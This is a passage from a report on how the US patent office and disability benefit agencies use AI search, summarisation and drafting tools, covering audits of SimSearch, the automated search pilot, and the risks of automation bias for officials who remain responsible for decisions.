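# AI in patent examination and disability claims: assisting officials or replacing them

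## How patents and disability claims are decided, and what AI can take over

Patent offices and disability benefit agencies apply written law to individual applications. Patent examiners, who decide whether an application may become a patent, search for earlier inventions and compare them with the new one. Claims processors, who gather the evidence on benefit claims or decide them, read medical records and compare them with legal criteria. Both jobs consist largely of finding and reading documents, and government agencies have begun to hand parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). The software assists the official in some programmes and decides the case in others.

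In December 2024 the United States paid almost $12.9 billion to more than 8.6 million disabled people through its main disability insurance programme, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* (2025). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a separate programme for people whose injuries or illnesses stem from military service. It paid over $195 billion to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist at its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office. VA reported 40 uses of AI across all its work in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025, according to the same testimony.

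When an official remains responsible for the decision, their ability to detect and correct the software's errors in practice depends heavily on which step of the procedure the software has taken over.

### The patent decision

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited period. The application describes the invention, usually with drawings, and includes one or more claims. Each claim is a single sentence that sets the limits of what the owner will control. *The patent examination process* (Smith, 2024), a set of training slides from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), compares the claims to a fence around a property.

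The examiner reads the application, checks that it describes the invention adequately, and determines the scope of each claim by giving its words their broadest reasonable meaning. The examiner then searches for prior art, which is the earlier patents, publications and products against which the office judges novelty and obviousness. Almost anything public before the filing date can count, in any language. Smith's list includes theses, blogs, videos and manuals.

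A patent claim fails for lack of novelty if one earlier document describes every element of it. If no single document does, the examiner asks whether the differences would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The examiner may combine several documents to show that they would have been.

Smith gives an example in which an applicant claims (1) a vehicle with four wheels, a fabric top and a seat, and (2) the same vehicle with a heated steering wheel. The examiner finds a Conestoga wagon, the covered wagon of American settlers. It looks nothing like the applicant's drawing, but it has all three elements of claim 1, so the examiner rejects that claim. The examiner also finds a sport utility vehicle with a hard top and a heated steering wheel, but can't reject claim 2 by combining the two, because a vehicle technician would have no reason to add a heated steering wheel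 to a wagon that has neither a steering wheel nor electricity. If the search also turned up a publication on a 1957 convertible with a cloth top, the examiner would reject claim 2 as well, because a technician would have good reason to add the heated wheel to that car.

The examiner explains any rejection of or objection to an application in a written document called an office action. The US Code, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Examination of Application*, requires the patent office to give reasons. Applicants usually reply with both arguments and amended claims. The examiner then reconsiders the application and either allows it or issues a final office action, after which the applicant can pay for another round of examination, appeal, or give up.

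An applicant can appeal once the examiner has rejected any claim twice. Three administrative patent judges review the record, and an applicant who loses before them can go to court. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the judges decided 3,563 appeals, affirming the examiner in 59.9% and reversing in 31.7%, according to USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics* (2026). Applicants choose which rejections to appeal, so the reversal rate does not measure how often examiners err overall. The reversals do suggest that qualified people can disagree about the same record, which makes it harder to score software against a single right answer.

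### The disability decision

A claim for Social Security disability insurance starts at a local field office, which checks non-medical requirements such as age, employment and insurance coverage. The office then sends the file to a state agency, which gathers the medical evidence. According to the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determination Process*, the agency's staff ask the claimant's own doctors first, and arrange a special examination if the records are missing or insufficient for a decision.

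The agency then applies a five-step test. The Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025) fixes the order of the steps, and the adjudicator (Social Security's word for a claims processor) normally stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the claimant is not disabled.
2. Is the impairment severe, and does it meet the minimum duration? If not, the claimant is not disabled.
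3. Does the impairment match or equal an entry in the agency's list of disabling conditions? If so, the claimant is disabled.
4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the claimant is not disabled.
5. Could the claimant adjust to other work, given age, education and experience? If so, the claimant is not disabled; if not, the claimant is disabled.

Before step 4, the agency assesses the claimant's "residual functional capacity", meaning what the person can still do despite the impairment. Steps 4 and 5 both use that assessment, so a mistake in it carries through to the final decision.

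A disability examiner and a medical or psychological consultant normally make the determination together. Social Security Administration rules require a medical consultant to be a licensed physician. The agency's *Making disability determinations* lets the examiner act alone when no medical evidence exists and the claimant refuses an examination without good reason. Until December 2018, examiners could also act alone on certain fast-tracked claims if the outcome was fully favourable to the claimant.

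The Social Security Administration's *Notice of the initial determination* requires the agency to send the claimant a written notice giving its reasons in simple and clear language. If any part of the disability finding is unfavourable, the notice must also set out the evidence behind it. A dissatisfied claimant can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by the agency's Appeals Council, and can then sue in a federal district court. The agency's *Subpart J—Determinations, Administrative Review Process, and Reopening of Determinations and Decisions* also lets claimants present further information during this process, within some limits.

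Many claimants win benefits only through those appeals. Among workers who applied from 2014 through 2023, an average of 29% eventually won benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's annual report. Between 18 and 21% won at the initial stage, about 2% on reconsideration and about 7% at a hearing or above, so roughly three in ten awards came after an initial refusal. Not all of these awards corrected mistakes, because some reflected new evidence or a worsening condition.

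Veterans' claims follow a similar path, but after deciding whether military service caused or aggravated the condition, VA must also assign a rating. The rating represents the average percentage loss in earning capacity and largely determines the monthly payment, so VA can approve a claim and still pay too little or too much.

### The steps software can take over

Software can enter either procedure at six points. The table lists them from least to most influence on the outcome.

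| Step | Patent application | Disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find earlier documents that resemble the claims | Find the records that bear on the impairment |
| Summarise | Condense a long earlier patent to a paragraph | Condense years of treatment notes to a page |
| Sort | Route applications by technical field | Move likely awards to the front of the queue |
| Recommend | Propose that a claim lacks novelty | Propose a finding or a rating |
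| Draft | Write the office action | Write the notice and its reasons |
| Decide | Grant or refuse the patent | Grant or refuse the benefit |

*Decision support* is software that gathers, ranks or summarises evidence for an official who decides. *Triage* is sorting cases by predicted outcome or urgency, so that some go first or take a different route. A draft decision influences an official more than a bare recommendation does because it includes written reasons, and an official who disagrees has to refute them and write new ones.

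*Augmentation* means that software does part of the work and an official still makes the decision. *Replacement* means that software makes the decision, or does the part that determines it, and no official judges the case. The fullest form of replacement is *end-to-end automation*, in which software handles a claim from receipt through decision and payment with no human involved. Agencies' own terms do not always fit these categories. Thomas reports that VA expects generative AI, software that produces text and other content, to take on "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. That could mean a recommendation that a claims processor weighs against the file, or it could in effect be the decision.

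Agencies often answer such worries by promising a *human in the loop*. Under the definition Thomas takes from a 2020 governance framework published in Singapore, the software supplies only recommendations or input, while a person keeps full control, reviews the output and makes the final decision. An arrangement where someone approves results without examining them doesn't meet that definition.

Summaries make it hard to separate augmentation from replacement. In the example of Smith's vehicle, suppose that software summarizes the publication on the 1957 convertible and leaves out the cloth top. The examiner reads the summary, sees no mention of a fabric top, sets the document aside, and allows claim 2. The software's omission has then determined the outcome, even though the examiner signed the decision.

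The same can happen to a benefit claim. A shop assistant might have a 900-page medical file in which one specialist notes that she cannot stand for more than two hours a day. If the software's summary omits that note, an adjudicator working from the summary could find that she can stand for most of the day and deny her claim at step 4 because she could still do her old job. Social Security's regulation requires the agency to consider all the evidence in the case record, but the adjudicator would have considered only what the software included in the summary.

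Both invented cases formally count as augmentation, but no official judged the evidence on the one fact that mattered. Opening the original document would have exposed either mistake, so much depends on whether officials have the time and habit of doing so. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it left out, can discourage this check. Researchers have studied this bias in experiments.

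### Precision, recall and the missing document

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a tool finds things. Precision is the share of returned or flagged items that are correct or relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the tool finds.

An invented example shows the difference. Eight relevant documents exist. A search tool returns ten documents, of which six are relevant.

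- Precision = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60
- Recall = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

The examiner can read and discard the four irrelevant documents, which takes some time, but nothing on the screen shows that the two missing documents exist. This also makes recall the harder figure to measure, because someone has to establish by other means how many relevant documents there were to find.

Improving one measure can worsen the other. If the tool returned 40 documents, including all eight relevant ones, recall would rise to 1.00 and precision would fall to 0.20. The examiner would have to read 32 irrelevant documents and might start skimming.

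Average recall is also a poor measure of the harm in a particular case, because documents differ in importance. One document that describes every element of a patent claim is enough to defeat it, so a tool that finds seven of the eight relevant documents has failed if it misses that one. The examiner has the burden of proof for rejecting a claim, so when the search misses the decisive document, the office grants the patent. In a disability claim, a missed record is more likely to hide an impairment, which probably leads to a refusal.

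### What the errors cost

A wrongful patent burdens competitors, who have to design around it, pay for a licence, or pay to challenge it. Outsiders can send the office relevant documents while an application is pending, but only if they know about it and act within a statutory window. After the grant, they can petition the office's appeal board to cancel claims. The board closed 875 such petitions between October 2025 and March 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). It declined to open a review in 52% of them and found every claim at issue unpatentable in 17%. The board can decline a review without finding the patent valid, so these figures don't measure how many bad patents remain in force. A wrongful refusal harms the inventor, who loses protection or pays for an appeal.

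A person wrongly denied disability benefits goes without income during the appeal. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reports agency figures showing that hearing-level cases took an average of 265 days, which the agency described as the lowest level in two decades. A wrongful award costs public money and can continue for years. Benefits averaged about $1,500 per beneficiary in December 2024, based on the totals for that month.

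Wrongful refusals are also more likely to be reported than wrongful grants. A refused claimant or inventor receives written reasons and has a strong incentive to object, while someone who receives a benefit or patent by mistake is unlikely to appeal. An agency that judges its software by the number of appeals will therefore see some of the wrongful refusals but almost none of the wrongful grants, which only audits or outside challengers are likely to uncover.

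### Three senses of responsibility

An official can be responsible for a decision because they sign it, can change it, or answer for it afterwards. Public agencies divided these roles among different people long before they used AI.

Signing means putting one's name or office to the result. Under American patent law, the Director of the patent office has the duty to examine applications and issue patents (USPTO, *Statutory Authority for Examination*), although examiners do the examining. In disability cases, the state agency certifies each determination to the Social Security Administration.

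To be able to change a decision, an official needs formal authority, access to the evidence, enough time to read it, and enough knowledge to notice that something is wrong. Appeal judges also have this authority, but they act months later and only if somebody appeals.

Answering for a decision means explaining it, defending it when challenged and accepting the consequences if it was wrong. A patent office action becomes part of a record that parties can rely on in later court proceedings. Under the Social Security Administration's regulation, however, the state agency that certifies a disability determination has no duty to defend it in court.

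AI can widen these gaps. Thomas warns that even the designers of a generative system may not fully understand how it produces its output, which limits users' ability to detect errors, and that it can be hard to identify who is accountable for the resulting decision. Thomas expects this to complicate matters for claims processors and for veterans who appeal. A claims processor who signs a draft without time to open the records behind it may still have to answer for the outcome, despite having had little chance to change it.

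## AI search for prior art at the US patent office

US patent examiners use AI mainly to find prior art. Their main tool, Similarity Search (SimSearch), compares the text of an application with earlier patent documents and lists the closest ones. SimSearch is decision support because the examiner decides whether any of those documents counts against the claims.

### How similarity search works

Before SimSearch, examiners had a tool that drew keywords from an application and looked for US patents and published applications with matching word frequencies. A search with the old tool could take hours, while SimSearch takes seconds, according to the USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022). Word matching also tends to miss documents that describe the same thing in different words. For example, an application might use the word "convertible" where an earlier patent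 has "a vehicle with a collapsible fabric roof".

SimSearch uses trained AI models instead. The legal publisher Mondaq explains how models of this kind handle text. The model converts a passage into a vector, a list of numbers that fixes the passage's position in a space with many dimensions. Directions in that space correspond to features of meaning, such as the technical field or the function of a component. Passages with similar meanings therefore lie close together even if they share few words. A search runs as follows:

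1. The examiner selects material from the application, such as the abstract, the description, the claims and the classification symbols.
2. The model converts the selection into a vector.
3. The software compares this vector with those of earlier patent documents and lists the closest.
4. The examiner reads the results, gives extra weight to particular passages or symbols, and searches again.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, *a* and *b*:

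similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The USPTO does not specify in its notices on SimSearch which measure the tool uses.

Invented two-number vectors show the effect of reweighting. Take the vehicle with a fabric top and a heated steering wheel from Smith's training slides, and let the first number stand for vehicle structure and the second for heating. The whole application has the vector (4, 3). When the examiner emphasises the passages on the body and roof, the query becomes (12, 5).

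| Earlier document | Vector | Score against whole application | Score with body and roof emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport utility vehicle with heated steering wheel | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Convertible with cloth top | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Heated office chair | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The emphasis moves the convertible from second place to first. In a real search of millions of documents, the convertible might move from far down the list to the first screen. The examiner needs the convertible and the sport utility vehicle together to reject the claim to a heated wheel, and may need more than one query to find both.

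Examiners can also emphasise symbols from the Cooperative Patent Classification, a scheme of subject codes that USPTO shares with the European Patent Office. For example, the symbol A23G 9/086 covers machines that make ice cream in batches in a rotating container. This example comes from *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), an audit of USPTO's AI tools by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General.

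Wrong classification symbols can mislead a search. *Intellectual Property* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report on patent examination, includes complaints from examiners about misclassified applications. If the office grants a patent on a misclassified application, the patent joins the prior art under the wrong symbol, where later examiners may not find it.

The USPTO trains the models on the text of patents and published applications, their classifications, the citations between them, and people's ratings of how similar two documents are. It leaves out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias. Because citations partly record what earlier examiners found, the models may miss some of what earlier searches missed.

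SimSearch returns only US and foreign patent documents, so examiners need other tools to find other prior art, such as theses and product manuals.

### Searching by image

SimSearch works from text. The law firm OBWB objects in *AI Use at the USPTO* that the tool ignores an application's figures, which can convey a mechanical invention better than the description does.

USPTO gives its image search tool, DesignVision, only to examiners of design patents, which protect a product's appearance. The examiner can upload up to seven images as a single query. The software compares them with designs and trademarks from more than 80 registers worldwide and sorts the results by visual similarity. The examiner can adjust the weight of visual features, focus on one part of an image, and filter by text or classification. USPTO's *Design Vision* (2025) presents the tool as an addition to examiners' other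 search tools and leaves open whether utility examiners, who handle patents on how things work, will get it later.

The office was still looking for a better search tool in 2026, when it asked vendors for information on AI image search for both design and utility applications, according to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*. Aaron Capron, a patent lawyer and former examiner, told FedScoop that some large language models have trouble with figures and that applicants draw them in many different ways.

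### What examiners must do with the results

SimSearch was optional when the USPTO introduced it in 2022. According to the National Law Review, the office later required some groups of examiners to use it. It then extended the requirement to all utility and plant applications. Brian Hanlon, an assistant commissioner for patents, announced the general requirement on 24 October 2025 in *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025). The MPEP is the manual that examiners follow.

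Examiners must also record the search, including the query, in the application file. The search history lists every document the query retrieved and any text or symbols the examiner emphasised. The office withholds some of these details when they would reveal a confidential application.

Neither the memo nor the manual changes it announces require examiners to cite any of the results. Examiners can disregard the whole list if nothing on it is relevant to the claims.

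If a competitor challenges an issued patent with a document that the examiner never cited, the SimSearch history shows whether the software found it. If it did, the examiner either overlooked the document or judged it irrelevant. The history cannot show which, because the memo does not ask examiners to record which results they opened or why they rejected them.

### The Automated Search Pilot

In October 2025 the USPTO began a trial in which AI software searches for prior art before an examiner has seen the application. Under the rules in USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), only new utility applications qualified, excluding continuations of earlier applications and applications that entered the US system from an international filing. Applicants had to file electronically and petition to join on the same day. The fee was $450 for large applicants, $180 for small ones and $90 for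 the smallest category, according to the law firm Finnegan.

The software uses the application's classification, description, claims and abstract to search databases that include US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents. The office then sends the applicant an Automated Search Results Notice listing up to 10 documents in order of estimated relevance. At launch, the USPTO called this a "top ten list" of potential prior art issues.

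The notice is not an office action, and the applicant does not have to respond. The applicant can amend the claims, ask to defer examination, or abandon the application and recover the search fee and any fees for extra claims.

Few applicants joined. The office had planned for at least 1,600 applications, but in March 2026 USPTO doubled the target to 3,200 and waived the fee. By 16 April it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The 76 grants are just over 2% of the enlarged target, although the office may not yet have ruled on some petitions. On the same day USPTO (2026) moved the closing date from 20 April to 1 June, saying it needed more information to evaluate the programme.

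The pilot has since closed. USPTO gives no final participation figures or results on its web page for the programme.

Low enrolment is weak evidence about the quality of the searches. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* attributes it to doubt among patent lawyers about whether the results are worth the trouble. But the same-day petition and the exclusion of continuing applications also limited enrolment, and most applicants had no results to judge by.

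The small sample will make the pilot hard to evaluate. The 76 applications accepted by mid-April averaged fewer than ten for each of the eight technology centres involved, and their owners had chosen to take part. USPTO promised to follow GAO's five recommended practices for pilots where they apply, including setting clear objectives and evaluating outcomes. GAO had found that only two of 14 earlier USPTO pilots met all five.

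### When the software searches first

The automated notice lists each document's number, date, inventor and classification. Unlike an office action, it gives no reasons, so the applicant has to work out which claim, if any, each document could be used to reject.

An early automated notice could still ease one difficulty in examination. Some applicants file very broad claims and then rewrite them after the first office action, when the examiner has much less time left. USPTO measures examiners' output in "counts", and an examiner earns 1.25 for a first action but at most 0.5 for a later one. One examiner told GAO that examiners get four hours for a final rejection, even if the applicant has rewritten every claim. If the notice prompts applicants to narrow their claims at the start, examiners can spend most of their time on the claims that applicants want.

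Applicants risk responding to the wrong documents. An inventor might give up part of a claim to avoid a document that an examiner would have dismissed, or amend around all ten listed documents and then receive a rejection based on an eleventh. An applicant might also abandon the application because of the list. That would be the applicant's choice, but no official would have checked the ranking that prompted it.

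Under the pilot's rules, examiners treat the ten documents like any others in the office's search files, and need to list one formally only if they rely on it in a rejection. Experiments on machine-assisted search could test whether a ready-made list discourages people from searching further.

A small test at the patent office suggests that examiners who have already reached a decision rarely change it after reading an applicant's list of earlier patents. Applicants must disclose relevant earlier patents that they know of, and examiners often complain about the length of these disclosures. In 2024, USPTO had one group of examiners decide on patentability before reading the applicant's list. About 93% did not change their first office action after reading it, according to preliminary results that GAO reports. The lists came from applicants, not AI, and the test does not show what the examiners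 would have decided if they had started from the list.

A second search helps most when it tends to miss different documents from the first. In the pilot, examiners must run SimSearch after the automated search. USPTO describes the training data for the two in nearly the same terms, so they may well miss the same documents. If so, the examiner's keyword searches and knowledge of the field are the more independent check.

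The documents listed in the notice do not appear on the front of the patent unless the examiner or the applicant formally cites them, and examiners of later related applications will not necessarily consider them. An anonymous reader commenting on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool* argued that careful applicants would feel obliged to submit all ten documents back to the office at their own expense.

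### How good the results are

The most favourable figure comes from Jamie Holcombe, the patent office's former chief information officer, who said that 30% of references result from SimSearch. The National Law Review reports the figure without giving a source, the period it covers or which references were counted. They could be all the documents that examiners cite, only those they use to reject claims, or only those in applications where the examiner ran SimSearch.

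Suppose an examiner cites ten documents. Three came from SimSearch and serve as general background, while the two that support the rejection came from a keyword search. SimSearch would have supplied 30% of the references and contributed nothing to the decision. Examiners might also have found some of the documents SimSearch supplied without it. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear how often the tool finds the main document behind a rejection.

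Examiners have been mostly unenthusiastic. In a survey by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 36% of respondents who had used the tools were satisfied with SimSearch, and 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document, a related feature that starts from a document the examiner has already found. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners completed the survey, and the auditors warn that the results do not represent the whole workforce. In the patent office's own surveys, examiners reported in 2023 that the AI tools lengthened examination and were not yet useful, and in early 2024, 46% were dissatisfied with their prior art search tools in general. Examiners in GAO's focus groups also described search software that crashed or stopped responding.

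These complaints predate the general requirement to use SimSearch, and the office says it updates its models regularly. The more recent evidence is anecdotal. In October 2025 an anonymous commenter on IPWatchdog, who claimed to be an examiner, wrote that a search on Google Patents would give results twice as good as the internal tool's. In April 2026 an anonymous patent attorney commented on the same site that, of the ten documents listed in a notice a client had received in the pilot, three were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven were irrelevant.

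On the attorney's account, that search had a precision of at most 0.3. One case cannot establish how the tool performs in general. Even a perfect search returns poor matches when an invention is truly new, because no close document exists, so low precision on a single list doesn't show whether the software missed anything.

The USPTO could answer these questions with its own data, but auditors from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that it had not tried to. They reported that the office had spent about $71.5 million on the AI search tools by July 2024 and could not say whether the tools provided the intended benefit. It tracked how many examiners used them but did not check whether searches improved. An official told the auditors that the office had broadly defined success as releasing the tool. The then director had ordered the project, and the office did not consult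 examiners before development began.

GAO similarly found that USPTO had not assessed whether the AI features turned up more appropriate prior art, although examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with them by September 2023. Use is an even weaker measure of whether the features help now that examiners are required to use them. USPTO accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included setting measurable objectives for the search tool. An official said the office had begun to collect evidence on whether the tool reduces rework.

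Outsiders can't run the comparison because the office has not opened SimSearch to the public. In a notice on More Like This Document, USPTO said contract and cost issues prevented public access. The inspector general noted that federal law requires the office to make its search systems available to the public.

### How the office measures correct examination

The USPTO considers a patent good quality if it meets the legal requirements. Reviewers check four of these: eligible subject matter, novelty, non-obviousness and clear disclosure. Supervisors review individual examiners' work, and a separate quality assurance office reviews a random sample of completed office actions.

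GAO found that supervisors' reviews probably overstate how well examiners do. Supervisors normally review at least eight of each examiner's actions a year and do not have to choose them at random. One examiner said their supervisor let them pick which actions to submit. The office then calculates an error rate by dividing the number of reviewed actions with a clear error by the total number of actions the examiner issued that year, including those no supervisor reviewed.

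An average examiner issues about 140 actions a year. In GAO's example, a supervisor reviews eight of them and finds a clear error in every one. The official error rate is then 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7%, and the examiner passes because the limit is 6.49%. The examiner would fail only if the supervisor found errors in at least ten actions. Supervisors can also leave an error out of the calculation and handle it through coaching. About 84% of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality in fiscal year 2023.

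The random reviews are more informative. In fiscal year 2023, compliance with each of the four requirements ranged from 92% to 98%, but only 84% of patents met all four. The office sets no target for that combined figure. *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent...* (2025), a Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General audit of reviews of continuing applications, also found weaknesses in the review programme.

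Missing prior art is harder for a reviewer to catch than a badly argued rejection, because the reviewer has to search again and find what the examiner missed. Quality reviewers do assess the completeness of searches, but if they rely on the same software as the examiner, they will probably miss some of the same documents.

Courts provide an outside check on the patent office's decisions, but the patents they review are not typical. GAO cites research that found about 40% of litigated patents invalid. USPTO replies that companies tend to fight weak patents and pay for licences on strong ones, which would make the rate higher among litigated patents than among patents overall.

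None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. GAO noted that the patent office had not used its random reviews to test whether changes to prior art search had caused any improvement. The office could have done this while SimSearch was compulsory for only some groups of examiners, by comparing their error rates with those of similar groups without that requirement.

USPTO's notices on SimSearch, DesignVision and the pilot give no figures for precision or recall. The office could estimate precision fairly easily by asking examiners to mark which results were relevant. To estimate recall, it could take patents that its appeal board later cancelled over documents the examiner had not cited, run SimSearch on the original applications, and count how often the decisive document appeared near the top of the results. Challenged patents are not typical, and the office would need to keep the test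 cases out of the training data, but it would still learn more from this test than from counting queries.

### Limited time and legal relevance

The first argument for the tools is the office's workload. Nearly 774,000 applications were waiting for a first examination in spring 2026, according to FedScoop, and applicants waited almost two and a half years for a final decision. The office had about 8,800 examiners, excluding those who handle designs, so there were roughly 88 unexamined applications for each. Examiners have 20 hours per application on average, so the backlog alone would occupy all of them for close to a year.

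The time an examiner gets for an application depends on seniority and subject. An examiner who gets 16.6 hours for an application on fishing lures gets 27.7 for one on satellite communication. GAO estimates that searching takes 40 to 50% of that time, and the material to search keeps growing. The United States had issued more than 12 million patents by 2024, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015. In most of GAO's focus groups, examiners said they often don't have time to complete a thorough search.

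A tool that retrieves likely documents in seconds could help a great deal here, particularly with foreign patents and unfamiliar vocabulary. USPTO told GAO that AI search offsets the pressure of limited time and more complex applications, but the evidence so far does not establish this. The backlog fell from over 830,000 in May 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues*, 2025), but the office was hiring examiners as well as adding software. Mondaq also suggests that better searches may not shorten the wait much, because applicants who face stronger prior art may need more rounds of amendment and appeal.

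The main objection to similarity search is that a document can closely resemble an application but have no legal effect on it, or look quite different and still defeat it. In Smith's example, a covered wagon defeats a vehicle claim, even though a description of the wagon would share little vocabulary with an application about a modern car. The application may also contain many pages about engines and dashboards, which would skew the search results towards modern cars.

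Obviousness is harder still, because the examiner may need to combine two documents that each resemble only part of the invention. A ranking that scores documents one at a time doesn't identify the pair or show whether a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them. The examiner must also judge whether each document is "analogous", meaning it comes from the same field as the invention or addresses the same problem.

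IPWatchdog contrasts prior art search with a USPTO tool that assigns trademark applications to standard classes. That tool has had a smoother reception. Classification is a limited task with an answer that staff can check, while prior art search has no comparable set of correct answers.

The objection is strongest when someone uses the ranking alone, as an applicant in the pilot might. An examiner who has worked out what the claims cover can emphasise the right passages, run several queries, and add keyword searches for whatever the model is likely to miss. Irrelevant results then do little harm, but finding a missing document takes a separate search, which examiners have to fit into the same time allowance. Hanlon's memo makes SimSearch compulsory but doesn't mention any extra time for it. According to MLex's *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs* (2025), the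 office maintains that examiners already have enough time and that some trade-off between time and quality is necessary to keep waiting times down.

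## AI summaries, drafts and agents for US patent examiners

SimSearch finds documents, but the examiner still has to read and compare them. The USPTO has since begun developing generative AI to help with the analysis, from summarising an application to drafting the reasons for rejecting it. Most of these tools were still in testing or planning in autumn 2026, but the office was already giving examiners AI summaries of applications.

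### From a ban to 100,000 summaries

In 2023 Jamie Holcombe, then the USPTO's chief information officer, barred employees from using generative AI for any purpose because of concerns about security and bias, according to The National Law Review's *AI Usage by USPTO Employees* (2024). The office later built its own system, Scout, which staff use through a chat assistant. OBWB reports that staff can choose from large language models including versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT.

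Scout had just over 200 users in July 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI Innovation* (2025). FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* reports Deborah Stephens, Holcombe's successor, as saying that more than 7,000 people were using it daily or weekly by September 2026. That figure covers the whole agency, including the lawyers who examine trademarks, so it doesn't show how many patent examiners use Scout or what they use it for.

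The trade publication MeriTalk reported in August 2025 that Holcombe wanted new examiners to ask Scout about the examination manual "without having to bother their supervisory patent examiner". But officials said at a USPTO webinar on 29 April 2026 that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination. *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), an account of the webinar by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, adds that the office gave supervisory examiners a generative tool in summer 2025 to see whether it saved time and improved quality.

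Within months, the office had introduced a separate tool that summarises applications for examiners. Stephens said in September 2026 that it had produced more than 100,000 summaries, or about eleven per examiner. It isn't clear from her remarks whether the office has lifted the April restriction or made an exception for summaries. She described drafting office actions as a future capability.

| Tool | What patent examiners may do with it |
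|---|---|
| SimSearch | Must run it on utility and plant applications |
| Application summaries | May read them; in use by September 2026 |
| Scout | Could not use it for official examination in April 2026; no clear public statement since |
| Claim interpretation, comparison with prior art, eligibility analysis | Supervisors were testing generative AI in April 2026, with small pilots for examiners planned over the following year |
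| Office action drafting | Not yet available in September 2026 |
| Agents | Described by the acting patents commissioner in October 2026; permitted uses unclear |

An agent is software that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as searching, reading the results and searching again. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving agents to examiners could shorten review to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). He presumably meant conversations between examiners and applicants, which can settle a disagreement faster than letters.

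Mondaq's *USPTO's AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants* describes agents that could search repeatedly and give the examiner a list of documents, and more advanced ones that could also write a first draft of the office action. The more advanced agents would take over more of the examiner's work. An examiner who receives only a list still has to work out what the documents mean for the claims, but a draft gives the examiner a conclusion and supporting arguments to start from.

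### Clerical work and legal judgement

At the April webinar, officials described tools for nearly every part of patent examination. Most of these tasks combine clerical work, which another person could check against the documents, with legal judgement, on which competent examiners might disagree. Smith's example of the vehicle with four wheels, a fabric top and a seat helps distinguish the two kinds of work.

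The first task is interpreting the claims. Software would draft an analysis of the broadest reasonable meaning of their words, which requires legal judgement. If an application discusses only cars and the draft therefore defines "vehicle" as something with an engine, the Conestoga wagon no longer counts against the claim, and the examiner may allow a claim that should fail. Every later step depends on claim interpretation, yet it is among the tasks the office plans to test first.

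Summarising the invention is closer to clerical work, especially if each statement links to its source passage, but deciding what to leave out still requires judging what matters. The office wants these summaries to guide the examiner's analysis of whether the invention is eligible for a patent and whether the application describes it adequately, so an omission could affect both conclusions.

Software would also trace an application's filing dates, which determine what counts as prior art. Following a chain of related applications is clerical, but a claim gets an earlier application's date only if that application adequately describes what the claim covers, and deciding that is a legal question. Suppose an inventor described the fabric-topped vehicle in 2019 and added the heated steering wheel in a related application in 2021. If the 2019 application didn't adequately describe the heated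 wheel, a competitor's 2020 publication could count against the claim to the wheel but not against the original claim.

The software would compare a claim with prior art by matching each element of the claim to a passage in an earlier document. If the claim recites a "fabric top" and the earlier document describes a wagon with a canvas cover stretched over hoops, finding that passage is clerical work, but deciding that the cover is a "fabric top" takes legal judgement. This comparison almost settles the question of novelty, so an examiner who accepts a chart matching every element has in effect accepted the rejection.

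Judging obviousness involves the least clerical work. The tool would propose combinations of documents and draft reasons why a skilled person would have combined them. A language model can write a fluent reason for combining almost any two documents, including the wagon and the sport utility vehicle with the heated steering wheel, so the examiner has to notice when the reason is bad. OBWB reports an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that combine five or more documents, and suggests that examiners may be relying too heavily on SimSearch's ranked lists. The firm calls this evidence anecdotal.

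The software would provide what officials called step-by-step scaffolds for deciding eligibility. US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, laws of nature or natural phenomena themselves. An examiner asks whether a claim is directed to one of these and, if so, whether it adds enough to be eligible anyway. Ordering these questions is clerical work, but the answers are often contested. Snell & Wilmer sees a widening gap between the courts and the patent office on eligibility, so examiners using a tool that follows the office's guidance exactly could still grant patents that a court would reject.

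The tool would also flag unclear wording and claims that the description doesn't support. Some of these checks are nearly mechanical, such as noticing that a claim refers to "the heated wheel" without first introducing one. Deciding whether the description would enable a skilled person to make the invention takes judgement.

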